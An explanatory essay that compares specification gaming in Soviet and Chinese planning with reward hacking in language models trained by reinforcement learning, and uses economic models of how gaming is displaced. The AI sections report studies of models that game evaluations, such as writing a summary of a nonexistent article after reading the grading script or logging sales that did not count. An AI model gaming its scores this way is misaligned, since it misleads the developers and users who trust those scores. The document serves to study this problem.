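# Does adding more objectives reduce specification gaming or move it elsewhere?

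## What specification gaming is, and how factories and models are scored

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated measure in a way that fails the measure's purpose. For example, a steelworks may have to deliver a certain number of tonnes of sheet a year, while its customers want sheet in many thicknesses, much of it thin. Thick sheet takes less rolling per tonne, so the works rolls it thick. It truthfully reports that it fulfilled the plan, but its customers get metal they don't need. Soviet steelworks had a reputation for doing this.

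The true objective is what the planner wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, it is sheet that people can use without wasting steel. Tonnes are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. People who train AI systems often call specification gaming "reward hacking", and for trained models the two terms mean the same thing.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming when it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. A steelworks that makes bad steel and also misses its tonnage target isn't gaming, because its score is low. Neither is one that scores well by rolling thick plate for a shipyard that ordered it, because that output was intended. Identifying gaming therefore requires knowing what the measure was for as well as the score.

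The natural remedy is to measure something else as well, but the gaming may then move elsewhere. If the planner counts square metres of sheet metal instead of tonnes, the factory can roll the sheet too thin. If the planner sends an inspector to check thickness, the factory can neglect the finish, which isn't checked, or try to influence the inspector. Displacement is gaming that stops on one measure and reappears on another measure, on something unmeasured, or in the measuring itself. Soviet planners encountered it over decades of changing the rules for real factories. AI developers encounter it in training runs, which they can repeat with one reward changed and everything else held constant.

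### How a Soviet enterprise earned its bonuses

Gosplan, the Soviet State Planning Committee, dates from February 1921 (Kushnirsky 1982, *Soviet Planning*). From about 1930, compulsory annual plans extended to the enterprise, a factory or mine with its own director and accounts. Gosplan drew up the national plan, and each ministry divided its branch of industry's share among its enterprises. Regional councils took over much of the ministries' role between 1957 and 1965. Each enterprise received targets for several indicators, the planned quantities by which its superiors judged it.

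For a long time, planners put gross output (*val* in Russian) ahead of other indicators. Gross output is the total value of what an enterprise produces, including the materials it bought. Planners had a decent reason for relying on it. Harrison (2002) explains in *Economic Growth and Slowdown* that industry made far too many products, in too many qualities, for Moscow to control more than a handful of basic ones in physical units. By adding up output in roubles at planned prices, planners could use the same kind of target for a shoe factory or a turbine plant.

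It also gave managers several ways to reach the target without producing more of what anyone needed:

- Bought-in materials counted, so expensive inputs raised the total.
- Unfinished goods counted too. Kushnirsky describes managers who understated them when the plan was being drawn up and overstated them in the accounts afterwards, and an enterprise could meet its plan by finishing too little and letting half-made stock pile up.
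- A "new" product needed a new planned price. Harrison notes that enterprises used the occasion to bargain prices upwards.
- Goods counted whether or not anyone bought them. The prime minister himself, Kosygin (1965), in *On Improving Industrial Management*, complained of low-quality goods that stayed unsold while the enterprise that made them passed as having fulfilled its plan.

Harrison treats Soviet production statistics as a strong illustration of Goodhart's law, the rule that an indicator becomes distorted once someone uses it to control behaviour.

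Managers cared about the indicator because their pay depended on it, though how much varied over time. Granick's *Economic Innovation and Economic Management* (1978) gives the fullest account. In the autumn of 1934, bonuses made up 4 per cent of the earnings of managerial and professional staff in heavy industry. The share for industry was 11 per cent by 1940 and two to three times that during and just after the war. It had fallen to 8.9 per cent by 1964, then rose to about 27.5 per cent in 1973. The bonuses of the 1930s officially rewarded fulfilment of the whole plan, with no stated weights for its parts, but in practice gross output dominated.

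In the 1930s, career prospects mattered more to directors than bonuses. Between a quarter and a third of directors in various branches of heavy industry had held their posts for less than a year, and promotion or demotion depended on the overall judgement of superiors, who could consider more than gross output. From 1940, promotions and demotions became rare. Gross output then determined bonuses, and it also determined workers' wages, because by the late 1940s the surest way for a director to pay workers more was to raise gross output per worker. Granick concludes that between 1940 and 1965 a manager's expected lifetime earnings depended almost entirely on gross output. This assumes that managers cared only about money, which he calls unrealistic, so the conclusion is better read as a description of their incentives than of their actual motives.

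Planners also tended to set next year's target from this year's result, which economists call the ratchet effect. A director who beat the plan by a wide margin earned a single bonus but faced harder plans from then on, so directors had reason to hold back and keep labour and materials in reserve. Soviet writers complained of this in individual enterprises, but Granick had no enterprise figures to test it. If anything, his figures for whole ministries in the early 1950s point the other way, since a ministry that did well against its plan one year tended to do well again the next.

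The government tried to end the dominance of gross output through two main reforms. A resolution of 4 October 1965 put sales and profit at the top of a shorter list of indicators, but Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, judged that it had no lasting impact on the system. The government tried again with a decree of July 1979, whose measures included normative net output, an indicator that credits each product with a fixed, branch-average value added. Hewett called that decree "virtually stillborn".

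### How a model earns its reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that led to positive reward. In the paper's example of how this goes wrong, the same robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and may learn to push things under the table.

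Developers first train a language model to imitate a large body of text, which teaches it to write. They then use reinforcement learning to improve particular skills, such as mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training repeats three steps: the model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure computes a reward for each answer, and an update adjusts the model's internal numbers so that better-scoring answers become more likely and worse-scoring ones less likely.

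The reward can come from a program, such as one that runs the model's code against tests or compares its final numerical answer with a known solution. When no program can check the answer, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements. Many training runs use several scores at once, such as one each for correctness, format and length. Each score is called a reward component, and the formula that combines them into a single number is called the aggregation rule.

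A reward of 0.6 is good for a hard problem but poor for an easy one, so the update needs to judge each score relative to others on the same problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does this by having the model write a group of answers to each prompt, perhaps eight or sixteen. It scores them all, subtracts the group's average from each score and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, word by word, and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Usually, GRPO also limits how much one update can change any single word's probability and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

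GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare in the group, whether the success is a real solution or an exploit. Suppose eight attempts at a hard coding problem include seven honest failures, which score 0, and one program that exploits a flaw in the tests and scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the exploit gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest failure gets about −0.4. If four of the seven honest attempts had solved the problem, the same exploit would have had an advantage of only about 0.8. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the comparison contributes nothing to training, even if some of the answers are honest and others are not.

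### Gaming by AI systems at present

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. They tested leading models from several developers, including Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models. Every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

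Even the models at the low end produced clear cases. In one setting, the model had to complete a folder of tasks and save its answers, but a file that should have held an article to summarise was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, opened the scoring script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, which resembles the Soviet factory, a sales assistant was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could meet it only by logging sales that didn't count, such as a colleague's.

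These tests were built to tempt finished models, so the rates give little evidence of how often models game specifications in ordinary use, but they give some evidence of where the habit comes from. The researchers compared four pairs of models in which the second was trained from the first using reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks (combined with another training method in one pair). The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent in relative terms. On average the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in this kind of training. Part of the rise may reflect greater competence, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat at them. Still, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic itself attributes Claude Sonnet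 3.7's habit of writing code for the specific test cases at least partly to training that rewarded it.

Explicitly telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its task substantially reduced gaming but did not end it. Giving the model a way to decline the task had a similar effect. Both interventions act on a model that has already been trained, and the other option is to change the score.

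### Ways of adding an objective

A planner or developer who finds a measure gamed has roughly six options, and they differ more than the phrase "adding an objective" suggests.

- Replace the measure with one closer to the true objective, as when a steelworks answers for sales instead of tonnes.
- Lengthen the list, keeping tonnes and adding targets for assortment, quality and use of metal, without saying how much each is worth against the others.
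- Give each score a weight and add them up. The weights fix a rate of exchange, so that a known amount of one thing makes up for a shortfall in another.
- Measure the same thing twice, with a second inspector or a second reward model, in the hope that whatever fools one will not fool the other.
- Set a constraint, a limit that the enterprise or model must not cross, such as a maximum amount of metal per sheet. Staying further inside the limit earns nothing extra.
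- Make one goal a condition for the rest. Such a gate might give a model credit for a short answer only when the answer is correct.

Real schemes mix these methods. Granick reports that after 1965, Soviet bonus schemes used several indicators, with weights fixed in advance for at least the current year, and that one indicator was still closely related to gross output. These schemes partly replaced the old measure, added others and combined them in a weighted sum, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible for how managers then behaved.

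## How to tell less gaming from gaming that has moved

Once the planner checks thickness as well as tonnes, the steelworks' thickness figures look the same whether it has stopped gaming or has started neglecting the finish instead. To tell the two apart, the planner has to find out how the sheet's value to customers has changed.

### Four possible outcomes

Let V₀ be the sheet's value to customers before the planner adds the check, and V₁ its value afterwards, with the works making the same effort both times. R is what customers gain because the old gaming stops or shrinks. D is what they lose through gaming that starts or grows because of the change. Then:

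V₁ = V₀ + R − D

D is the amount of displacement. Suppose the sheet was worth 70 to customers at first and the right thickness adds 20. The outcome then depends on how much harm the neglected finish does:

| Outcome | R | D | V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming removed | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Gaming partly displaced | 20 | 8 | 82 |
| Gaming fully displaced | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Gaming made worse | 20 | 30 | 60 |

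"Removed" refers only to the thick rolling. If the works delivered late before the change and still does, late delivery counts in neither R nor D, because that neglect hasn't moved from anywhere else.

The works gets full marks for thickness in every row, so a better score on the added measure doesn't show which of the four outcomes occurred. It doesn't even show that R is above zero, because the director could raise the score without improving the sheet by persuading the inspector to record a false thickness.

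The comparison also has to hold effort constant. A factory that gets better rolling mills in the same year as the new check may deliver better sheet metal while gaming as much as before. If its bonuses double that year, it has more reason both to work and to cheat. For a model, equal effort means starting both training runs from the same model and giving them the same problems and the same amount of training. More training against a flawed reward can lower correctness while the reward rises, so if the new reward gets a longer run than the old one, the results could differ because of the extra training as well as the change in reward.

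Finding V₁ requires a held-out measure, one that tracks the true objective but plays no part in the reward or bonus. For the steelworks, it could be customers' records of how much metal they cut away and scrapped. For a model that writes code, it could be a set of careful tests that never affect its training. Nobody gains by gaming such a measure, so it stays believable until it becomes part of the reward or bonus. It also has to cover the places where gaming might have moved, since scrap records, for example, would show wasted metal but not a surface that rusts.

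### Where gaming can go

Gaming that leaves one measure has five main destinations:

- A quality that nobody measures, such as the finish of the sheet.
- The easiest of the measured qualities. A works with targets for tonnage, assortment and finish can put its effort into whichever is cheapest to meet and fall short on the others.
- The measuring or reporting. The works can misstate its output, or it can lean on the people who award a certificate such as the Soviet Seal of Quality.
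- The negotiation of targets, as when enterprises overstated their planned wage bills because the size of their bonus funds depended on them, a fault that the Soviet economist Fedorenko (1967) described in *Problems of Raising Efficiency*.
- Out of sight: penalising visible signs of gaming can reduce the signs more than the gaming.

Researchers can sometimes detect false reporting by comparing readings from just before and just after a change of instruments. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, using the Chinese government's city-by-city automation of air monitoring. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 per cent immediately after the switch and stayed higher. The air can't have become that much dirtier overnight in one city after another, so the earlier figures must have been too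 low.

An independent instrument can also help show whether gaming has fallen or moved. Chinese coal power plants had to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide by July 2014, and the monitors in their chimneys then showed concentrations falling by 13.9 per cent. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) found in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* that satellite measurements fell by only about half as much on average. Satellites also pick up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so false reporting may not explain the whole gap, but the chimney readings alone would not have revealed that there was one.

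### What happened to Chinese rivers when one pollutant counted

The best-measured evidence from planning comes from China, where the central government sets targets for local officials and promotes them partly on the results. For a long time economic growth counted most, which gave officials a reason to welcome polluting factories. They had even more reason to welcome them near the point where a river left their province, because the province kept the output while the dirty water flowed to its neighbour.

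The five-year plan for 2006–2010 added binding targets for sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, and for chemical oxygen demand (COD), which officials had to cut by 10 per cent. COD, the amount of oxygen needed to oxidise the organic matter in water, is easy to test and rises with discharges from paper mills and similar industries. Officials who missed the targets faced demerits or dismissal, and in 2007 the central government announced that these two targets would outweigh everything else they achieved.

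*Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015) compared river monitoring stations at provincial borders with stations inside provinces, before and after the change. New technology or a national clean-up campaign would affect both kinds of station, so a larger fall in pollution at the borders suggests that officials were responding to the target, because they had previously had the least reason to care about the water there. The data came from 499 stations between 2004 and 2010. The central government ran all of them, which limited local officials' chances to alter the figures.

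COD at border stations had averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre, about 70 per cent higher than inside provinces, according to the American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015). After the change, it fell across the country, and fell about 2 milligrams per litre further at the borders. Mercury, phenol and petroleum, which are worse for health than COD but weren't in the target, didn't improve significantly at the borders.

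The figures in Kahn, Li and Zhao's 2013 working paper, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, indicate that officials made an extra effort on COD at the borders and no detectable extra effort on petroleum, mercury or phenol. This falls short of displacement, because nothing suggests that they let petroleum rise in order to bring COD down. The average petroleum concentration across all stations fell by about 65 per cent between 2004 and 2010. In the terms of the equation, R was positive, but the study gives no good evidence that D was positive too.

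Two other measures help show whether the fall in COD was real. Organic pollution uses up the oxygen dissolved in water, so more dissolved oxygen means a cleaner river. By 2010, dissolved oxygen had risen by about 0.5 milligrams per litre more at border stations than elsewhere. The working paper mistakenly treats that rise as a deterioration. Dissolved oxygen wasn't part of the COD target, so it comes close to a held-out measure, and it improved. Biochemical oxygen demand, another measure of organic matter, is less reassuring because it showed no significant extra fall at the borders. But that estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with anything from an extra fall of nearly 3 milligrams per litre to an extra rise of nearly 2.

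Kahn and colleagues also found that COD at the borders fell fastest where the provincial Communist Party secretaries on both sides were 60 or younger and could still hope for promotion. Where both were over 60, it didn't change significantly. Pulp and paper mills produced about 2.5 per cent of industrial output but almost a third of industrial COD, and local governments control which land industry can use. New mills that opened in 2006–2008 were further from border stations than those that opened in 2003–2005, with no similar shift around stations inside provinces. Some of the gain at the borders may therefore have come from putting new pollution elsewhere.

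### Plants on either side of a monitoring station

A river monitoring station can't detect pollution that enters the water downstream of it. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) uses this to compare factories just upstream of stations with factories just downstream. The government had chosen most station sites for hydrological reasons, such as the river's depth and speed, when the readings had little political importance. The factories should therefore have been alike until 2003, when the central government set explicit water-quality targets for the stations and gave local officials a reason to treat the two groups differently.

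The study covered 161 stations from 2000 to 2007, with production data on 17,726 firms and emissions data on 9,797. Polluting plants just upstream of a station emitted 52 to 57 per cent less COD than those just downstream. The upstream plants also produced over 24 per cent less output from the same amount of labour, equipment and materials (their total factor productivity). They had bought water-treatment equipment, which produces nothing to sell, and they ran for about 200 fewer hours a year.

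He and colleagues have unusually good evidence that the target caused the productivity gap. The gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and appeared in 2003. Industries that don't pollute had no gap. In polluting industries, it faded within about 5 kilometres of the station, as expected if officials cared about the reading, because pollution from further upstream thins out before it reaches the station. The gap was also small and statistically insignificant where the city's party secretary was too old for promotion. Officials charged upstream plants higher discharge fees, although those plants discharged less.

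Automatic stations, which send their results directly to the central government, had a larger productivity gap between upstream and downstream firms than stations where technicians did the tests by hand. He et al. infer that some local officials had been adjusting the manual readings instead of cleaning the water. If so, instruments that were harder to falsify shifted effort from altering readings back to treating waste, but only upstream of the stations, where pollution affects the readings.

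The emissions figures come close to a held-out measure. Firms report them, government auditors check a random selection, and the law forbids regulators from using them to punish anyone, so firms have little to gain by lying. But the survey covers only the largest polluters in each county. An upstream plant that cuts its emissions enough can drop out of the survey, and then the true gap is larger than the measured one.

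The same gap between neighbouring plants could appear if upstream plants had cleaned up and downstream plants had done nothing, or if upstream plants had done nothing and downstream plants had more than doubled their discharges. To check whether one group affected the other, He and colleagues replaced the downstream plants with similar plants far from any station, compared productivity again and found no significant spillover. National industrial COD emissions also fell by 27.6 per cent between 2000 and 2007, which is hard to explain if pollution only moved from one side of the stations to the other.

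The most plausible reading is that pollution really fell, but that officials concentrated the clean-up where the stations would detect it, so the readings made the rivers look cleaner than they were. Whether the country was better off also depends on what the clean-up cost. He et al. estimate that the COD reductions cost more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial output, which a planner whose true objective includes output as well as clean water has to subtract from the benefits.

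In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues found something closer to displacement in the strict sense. Regulation was stricter along some parts of the Yangtze than others, and polluting activity moved upstream, where its waste did more damage to the people living downstream. The regulation caused this new harm, so it belongs in D.

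### Adding more pollutants to the list

If officials neglected ammonia because only COD counted, adding a target for ammonia should help. The Chinese government did add one in its plan for 2011–2015. Shen and Yang (2017), in *The Water Pollution Policy Regime Shift and Boundary Pollution*, used weekly readings from automatic stations to follow the gap between border and interior water through three periods. A larger number means that the borders were worse off:

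| Border reading minus interior reading | 2004–05 | 2006–10 | 2011–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COD, mg per litre (binding target from 2006) | 3.92 | 3.48 | 2.18 |
| Ammonia nitrogen, mg per litre (target from 2011) | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Distance of pH from neutral (no target) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The ammonia gap widened while only COD had a target and narrowed once ammonia had one too. The pH gap, which never had a target, stayed wide. Displacement would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Average ammonia levels fell across the whole network between 2004 and 2010, so border water may have improved too, but more slowly. Kahn and colleagues, with several times as many stations, found no significant widening at the borders over those years. The network that Shen and Yang used also grew from 73 stations to 145, so the later averages come partly from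 different places.

The narrowing after 2011 has a second possible cause. In June of that year, the government published its first water-quality assessment based on the stations, and failing it could harm an official's career. Until then, the binding target had mainly concerned total emissions, which a province could cut without cleaning the water at its borders. The new pollutant target and the new assessment began together, so the data can't separate their effects. When Shen and Yang compared border stations with matched interior ones, the narrowing for ammonia was too small to distinguish from chance.

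Meeting a target is weak evidence that the underlying problem has improved, as the Chinese government's own assessments show. In *Environmental Protection Planning of the 12th five-year plan* (2012), the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that the country had achieved all its environmental targets for 2006–2010, but conceded that the overall degradation of the environment was "not under effective control". Officials later met their targets for COD, ammonia, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, but an official quoted in China Daily's *New environmental guidelines shift focus, add two more air pollution targets* (2016) explained that this hadn't brought the improvement the country needed. The next plan added limits on fine particles and volatile organic compounds.

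### Why the Soviet record is weaker evidence

Soviet planners changed their indicators far more often than China changed its river targets, but the Soviet case has no comparison group like the interior stations or the downstream plants. Planners usually added an indicator for a whole branch of industry, in a year when prices, supplies and targets were also changing. Complaints from managers and officials are good evidence that a particular kind of gaming existed, but they can't show whether total gaming rose or fell from the year before.

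The reform of October 1965 might have provided a control group, because enterprises moved to the new system in batches from 1966 and could have been compared with those still waiting their turn. Profits at the enterprises that had moved were almost 25 per cent higher in 1966 than in 1965, and supporters of the reform compared their growth with that of the rest. Fedorenko objected that the authorities had moved only the most efficient enterprises, whose results were already above the average for their industry. The two groups might therefore have differed without any reform. Choosing efficient enterprises could also have made the reform look less effective than it was, since a well-run factory has less waste left to eliminate.

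Following the same enterprises through time would have helped, but Fedorenko lacked the figures. To judge a 25 per cent rise, he wanted to know how fast profits had grown in 1964 and 1965, after allowing for changes in prices and product range. The enterprises had also worked under the new rules for only 6 to 15 months, and some early gains, such as those from selling surplus stock, could happen only once. Overfulfilling the plan didn't prove much either, because a factory with a demanding plan might do well and still fall short of it.

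Even the profit figures he had showed no consistent source for the extra profit. Four machine-tool enterprises attributed 86 per cent of theirs to higher sales and the rest to lower costs, while a group of engineering plants attributed about three quarters of theirs to lower costs. Neither breakdown shows whether customers got more useful machines, which a held-out measure would have had to record.

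Soviet planners had few independent measures of a factory's output. Grossman (1960), in *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, points out that the same reports were used to check the plan, prepare the next one, and decide rewards and penalties, and that the people being judged often helped produce them. Strict penalties for false reporting and various institutional checks kept misreporting within limits. But the national output statistics came from those same reports, so a planner who doubted a factory's figures couldn't check them against the national ones.

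## When another measure brings the reward closer to the goal

The reasoning behind China's ammonia target applies to any measure that omits part of the goal. Effort goes to whatever earns the reward, so rewarding an omitted part should bring effort back to it.

Suppose a worker who cares only about pay has 12 hours to divide among three tasks, and spends a hours on the first, b on the second and c on the third. The true value of the work is √a + √b + √c. The first hour on a task adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41, so an even split produces the most value.

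| What the employer pays for | Hours on a, b, c | True value |
|---|---|---|
| √a | 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 |
| √a + √b | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 |
| √a + √b + √c | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 |

The second measure raises true value by 41 per cent, although the worker puts in no extra time and still ignores c. The third raises it by another 22 per cent.

The argument works here because the tasks compete for the same hours, each is valuable on its own, and the worker can raise a score only by doing the task. In real work, at least one of these conditions often doesn't hold.

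### What the proxy leaves out

A reward almost inevitably leaves something out. Economists expect contracts to be incomplete because writing down everything that matters is costly or impossible, and some terms are too hard to enforce. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes the same argument about rewards, and adds that developers sometimes can't engineer a reward for what they want.

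A proxy can also mismeasure a part of the goal that it includes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts both omissions and wrong assessments as proxy error. For example, tests for a program may not check its speed, or may check its output but accept some wrong answers. Adding a speed test fixes the omission, but the tests still accept those wrong answers. Using a single score is not a fault in itself, since one number can rank every answer to a task correctly.

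### Whether the tasks compete

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of an employee with several tasks. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each task and finds that effort burdensome. The employer can't see the effort, only noisy measures of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measure. Because the employee dislikes risk, noisy measures make incentive pay more expensive.

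Their main example is a teacher. Tests can measure basic skills, but not creative thinking. If the tests contain no noise, the best rate of pay for test results is:

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking skills gets harder as the teacher does more of it. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If the two kinds of teaching don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the school should pay a rate of 1, the full value of basic skills. If they compete and C₁₂ is 0.5, the rate falls to 0.5, because a higher rate would draw too much effort away from thinking skills. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, the rate rises to 1.5. The formula assumes that the teacher would teach some thinking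 skills without a bonus.

A good test of thinking skills would therefore both reward those skills and make it safer to pay well for basic ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully too. They also note that contracts for commercial buildings often include incentives for finishing on time, while contracts for home remodelling rarely do, and they attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality.

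A teacher has limited hours to divide among tasks, but it's less clear what a language model has to divide. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart*, a forum post, gives some evidence against assuming that a model's abilities compete. The research group Epoch AI combined 37 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which is possible because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. But that pattern comes from comparing different models, and a larger model with better training may be better at everything. It doesn't show that a developer can raise one score in a given model without lowering another.

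*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) treats capability and safety as two directions in a single model's internal representations and limits how much those representations can change in total. If the developer uses the whole change to improve capability, the gain in safety equals the gain in capability times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 60 degrees, safety improves half as much as capability. At 90 degrees it doesn't change, and at wider angles it gets worse. On this account, developers can measure whether two objectives compete in a given model, though the result depends on capability and safety really being straight-line directions.

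### The angle between the measure and the goal

Economists had already used an angle to compare a measure with a goal. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Budde's *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006) gives the formulas, using Feltham and Xie's 1994 model.

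Let d list the value of a unit of effort on each task, and y list how much a unit of effort on each task raises the score. The tasks don't affect each other's cost, and the cost of effort on each is half its square. The worker then puts in effort in proportion to y, whatever d is. If the worker doesn't mind risk and the employer sets the best rate of pay, together they get this share of the greatest possible surplus:

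cos²β = (d·y)² / ((d·d) × (y·y))

Here β is the angle between the two lists, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With three equally valuable tasks, d is (1, 1, 1). A measure that covers only one of them, (1, 0, 0), yields a third of the possible surplus, one that covers two yields two thirds, and one that covers all three yields all of it. The 12-hour example uses the same angles, but total time is fixed, so true value is 6 times the cosine itself, which gives 3.46 for one task (6 × 0.577) and 4.90 for two (6 × 0.816).

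Noise reduces these shares. In Budde's formula, noise in a complete measure can halve the surplus, which makes that measure worse than a noiseless one that covers only two tasks.

Budde also shows that the angle can mislead when effort on one task makes another easier or harder. In his example, only the first task has any value, but effort on either makes the other easier. A measure that credits both tasks equally appears only half aligned with the goal, yet it achieves three quarters of the possible surplus, because the worker would do some of the second task anyway. A measure's value depends on how close the resulting effort is to the best effort, which an employer can't see by comparing the measure with the goal.

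### When the worker can fake the new measure

Now suppose an inspector scores the second task, and the worker can spend g hours impressing the inspector. Those hours produce nothing of value. The score is √b + 2√g, and the employer pays for √a plus that score.

The worker divides the time so that an extra minute on any activity would add the same pay. That makes g four times a and four times b, so the worker spends 2 hours on a, 2 on b and 8 on the inspector. The paid score is 8.49, but true value is √2 + √2 = 2.83, down from 3.46 when the employer paid for √a alone. In the earlier equation, a measure of b that could not be faked would have raised true value by about 1.4 (R), and faking lowers it by about 2.1 (D).

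How much damage faking does depends on how well it pays. The table replaces the 2 in front of √g with other numbers:

| Pay for the first hour of faking, if the first hour of real work earns 1 | Hours on a, b, g | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 |
| 0.5 | 5.33, 5.33, 1.33 | 4.62 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| 1.41 | 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 |

The new measure breaks even at 1.41, so here it can do some good even if it is slightly easier to fake than to satisfy. This is because the worker soon runs out of good ways to impress the inspector and goes back to real work. Without these diminishing returns, the threshold is sharp. If an hour of faking counts exactly like k hours of real work, the score becomes √(b + kg), and the worker uses whichever adds more to the score per hour. When k is below 1, the worker fakes nothing and true value is 4.90. When k is 2, the worker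 spends 4 hours on a, 8 on faking and none on b, and true value falls to 2.

A new measure brings the reward closer to the goal only if it covers a part of the goal that the old measures omit and is harder to fake than to satisfy. How much harder it must be varies with the situation, but a measure that is much easier to fake than to satisfy can be worse than no measure.

The employer can also pay less for the suspect score. If the original inspector's score counts for a fifth as much, the worker spends 10 hours on a, 0.4 on b and 1.6 on the inspector, and true value is 3.79. That is slightly better than ignoring the inspector's score, but the employer needs to know well how easy faking is to find the right rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue more generally that when employees can manipulate a measure, the employer should set its reward by weighing the real work the reward brings against the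 effort it wastes.

They also mention a real case from 1989, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed her students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Trained models do something similar when they are rewarded for signs of quality. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that pad their answers to meet the wording of a criterion such as completeness, but not its meaning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions with a reward for surface features of legal writing. Its answers became longer and fuller of citations and jargon, but it stopped committing to a conclusion. On 84 held-out questions, the share of answers in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy, while the reward score rose.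 The few answers it gave were more often right than before, so it may still have been able to answer the questions correctly. The reward did not penalize failing to answer, and legal-sounding text was easier to produce than a correct conclusion.

Neglecting c and impressing the inspector are both gaming, but they need different remedies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends against combining the two kinds of gaming into one rate. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the task 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. This comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't measure whether R1-Zero also neglected qualities that nobody scored.

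### When every part is essential

So far, each task has been worth doing even if the worker neglects the others. But sheet steel of the right thickness is worthless if it rusts before anyone can use it. To represent this, let true value be a × b × c. Paying honestly for only the first task gives 12 × 0 × 0 = 0, and paying honestly for the first two gives 6 × 6 × 0 = 0. Adding the third measure raises true value to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

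In this situation, paying no bonus may be better than paying one that covers only some of the tasks. Suppose the worker would do six hours for a fixed wage and divide them as the employer asks. Two hours on each task would produce a true value of 8, while the 12 hours worked for a bonus based on two accurate measures produce none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result of this kind for a builder remodelling a home. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without those. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes the builder put all effort into punctuality, so a fixed fee is best. This result assumes the builder has no preference between the tasks. A builder who took some pride in careful work wouldn't abandon it for a tiny bonus.

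In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that keeps optimising a reward that includes only some of the attributes a person values. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a minimum. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that earns reward. This is why c ends at zero in the 12-hour example.

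Neglect can sometimes do more harm than that, as when a worker strips a machine for parts and leaves it worse than if nobody had touched it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, as there is more of it. Under that assumption, for any incomplete reward and any level of value, however low, the robot eventually brings the person down to that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Adding measures doesn't prevent this until the reward includes every attribute, so it can still happen with a reward that includes nine attributes out of ten.

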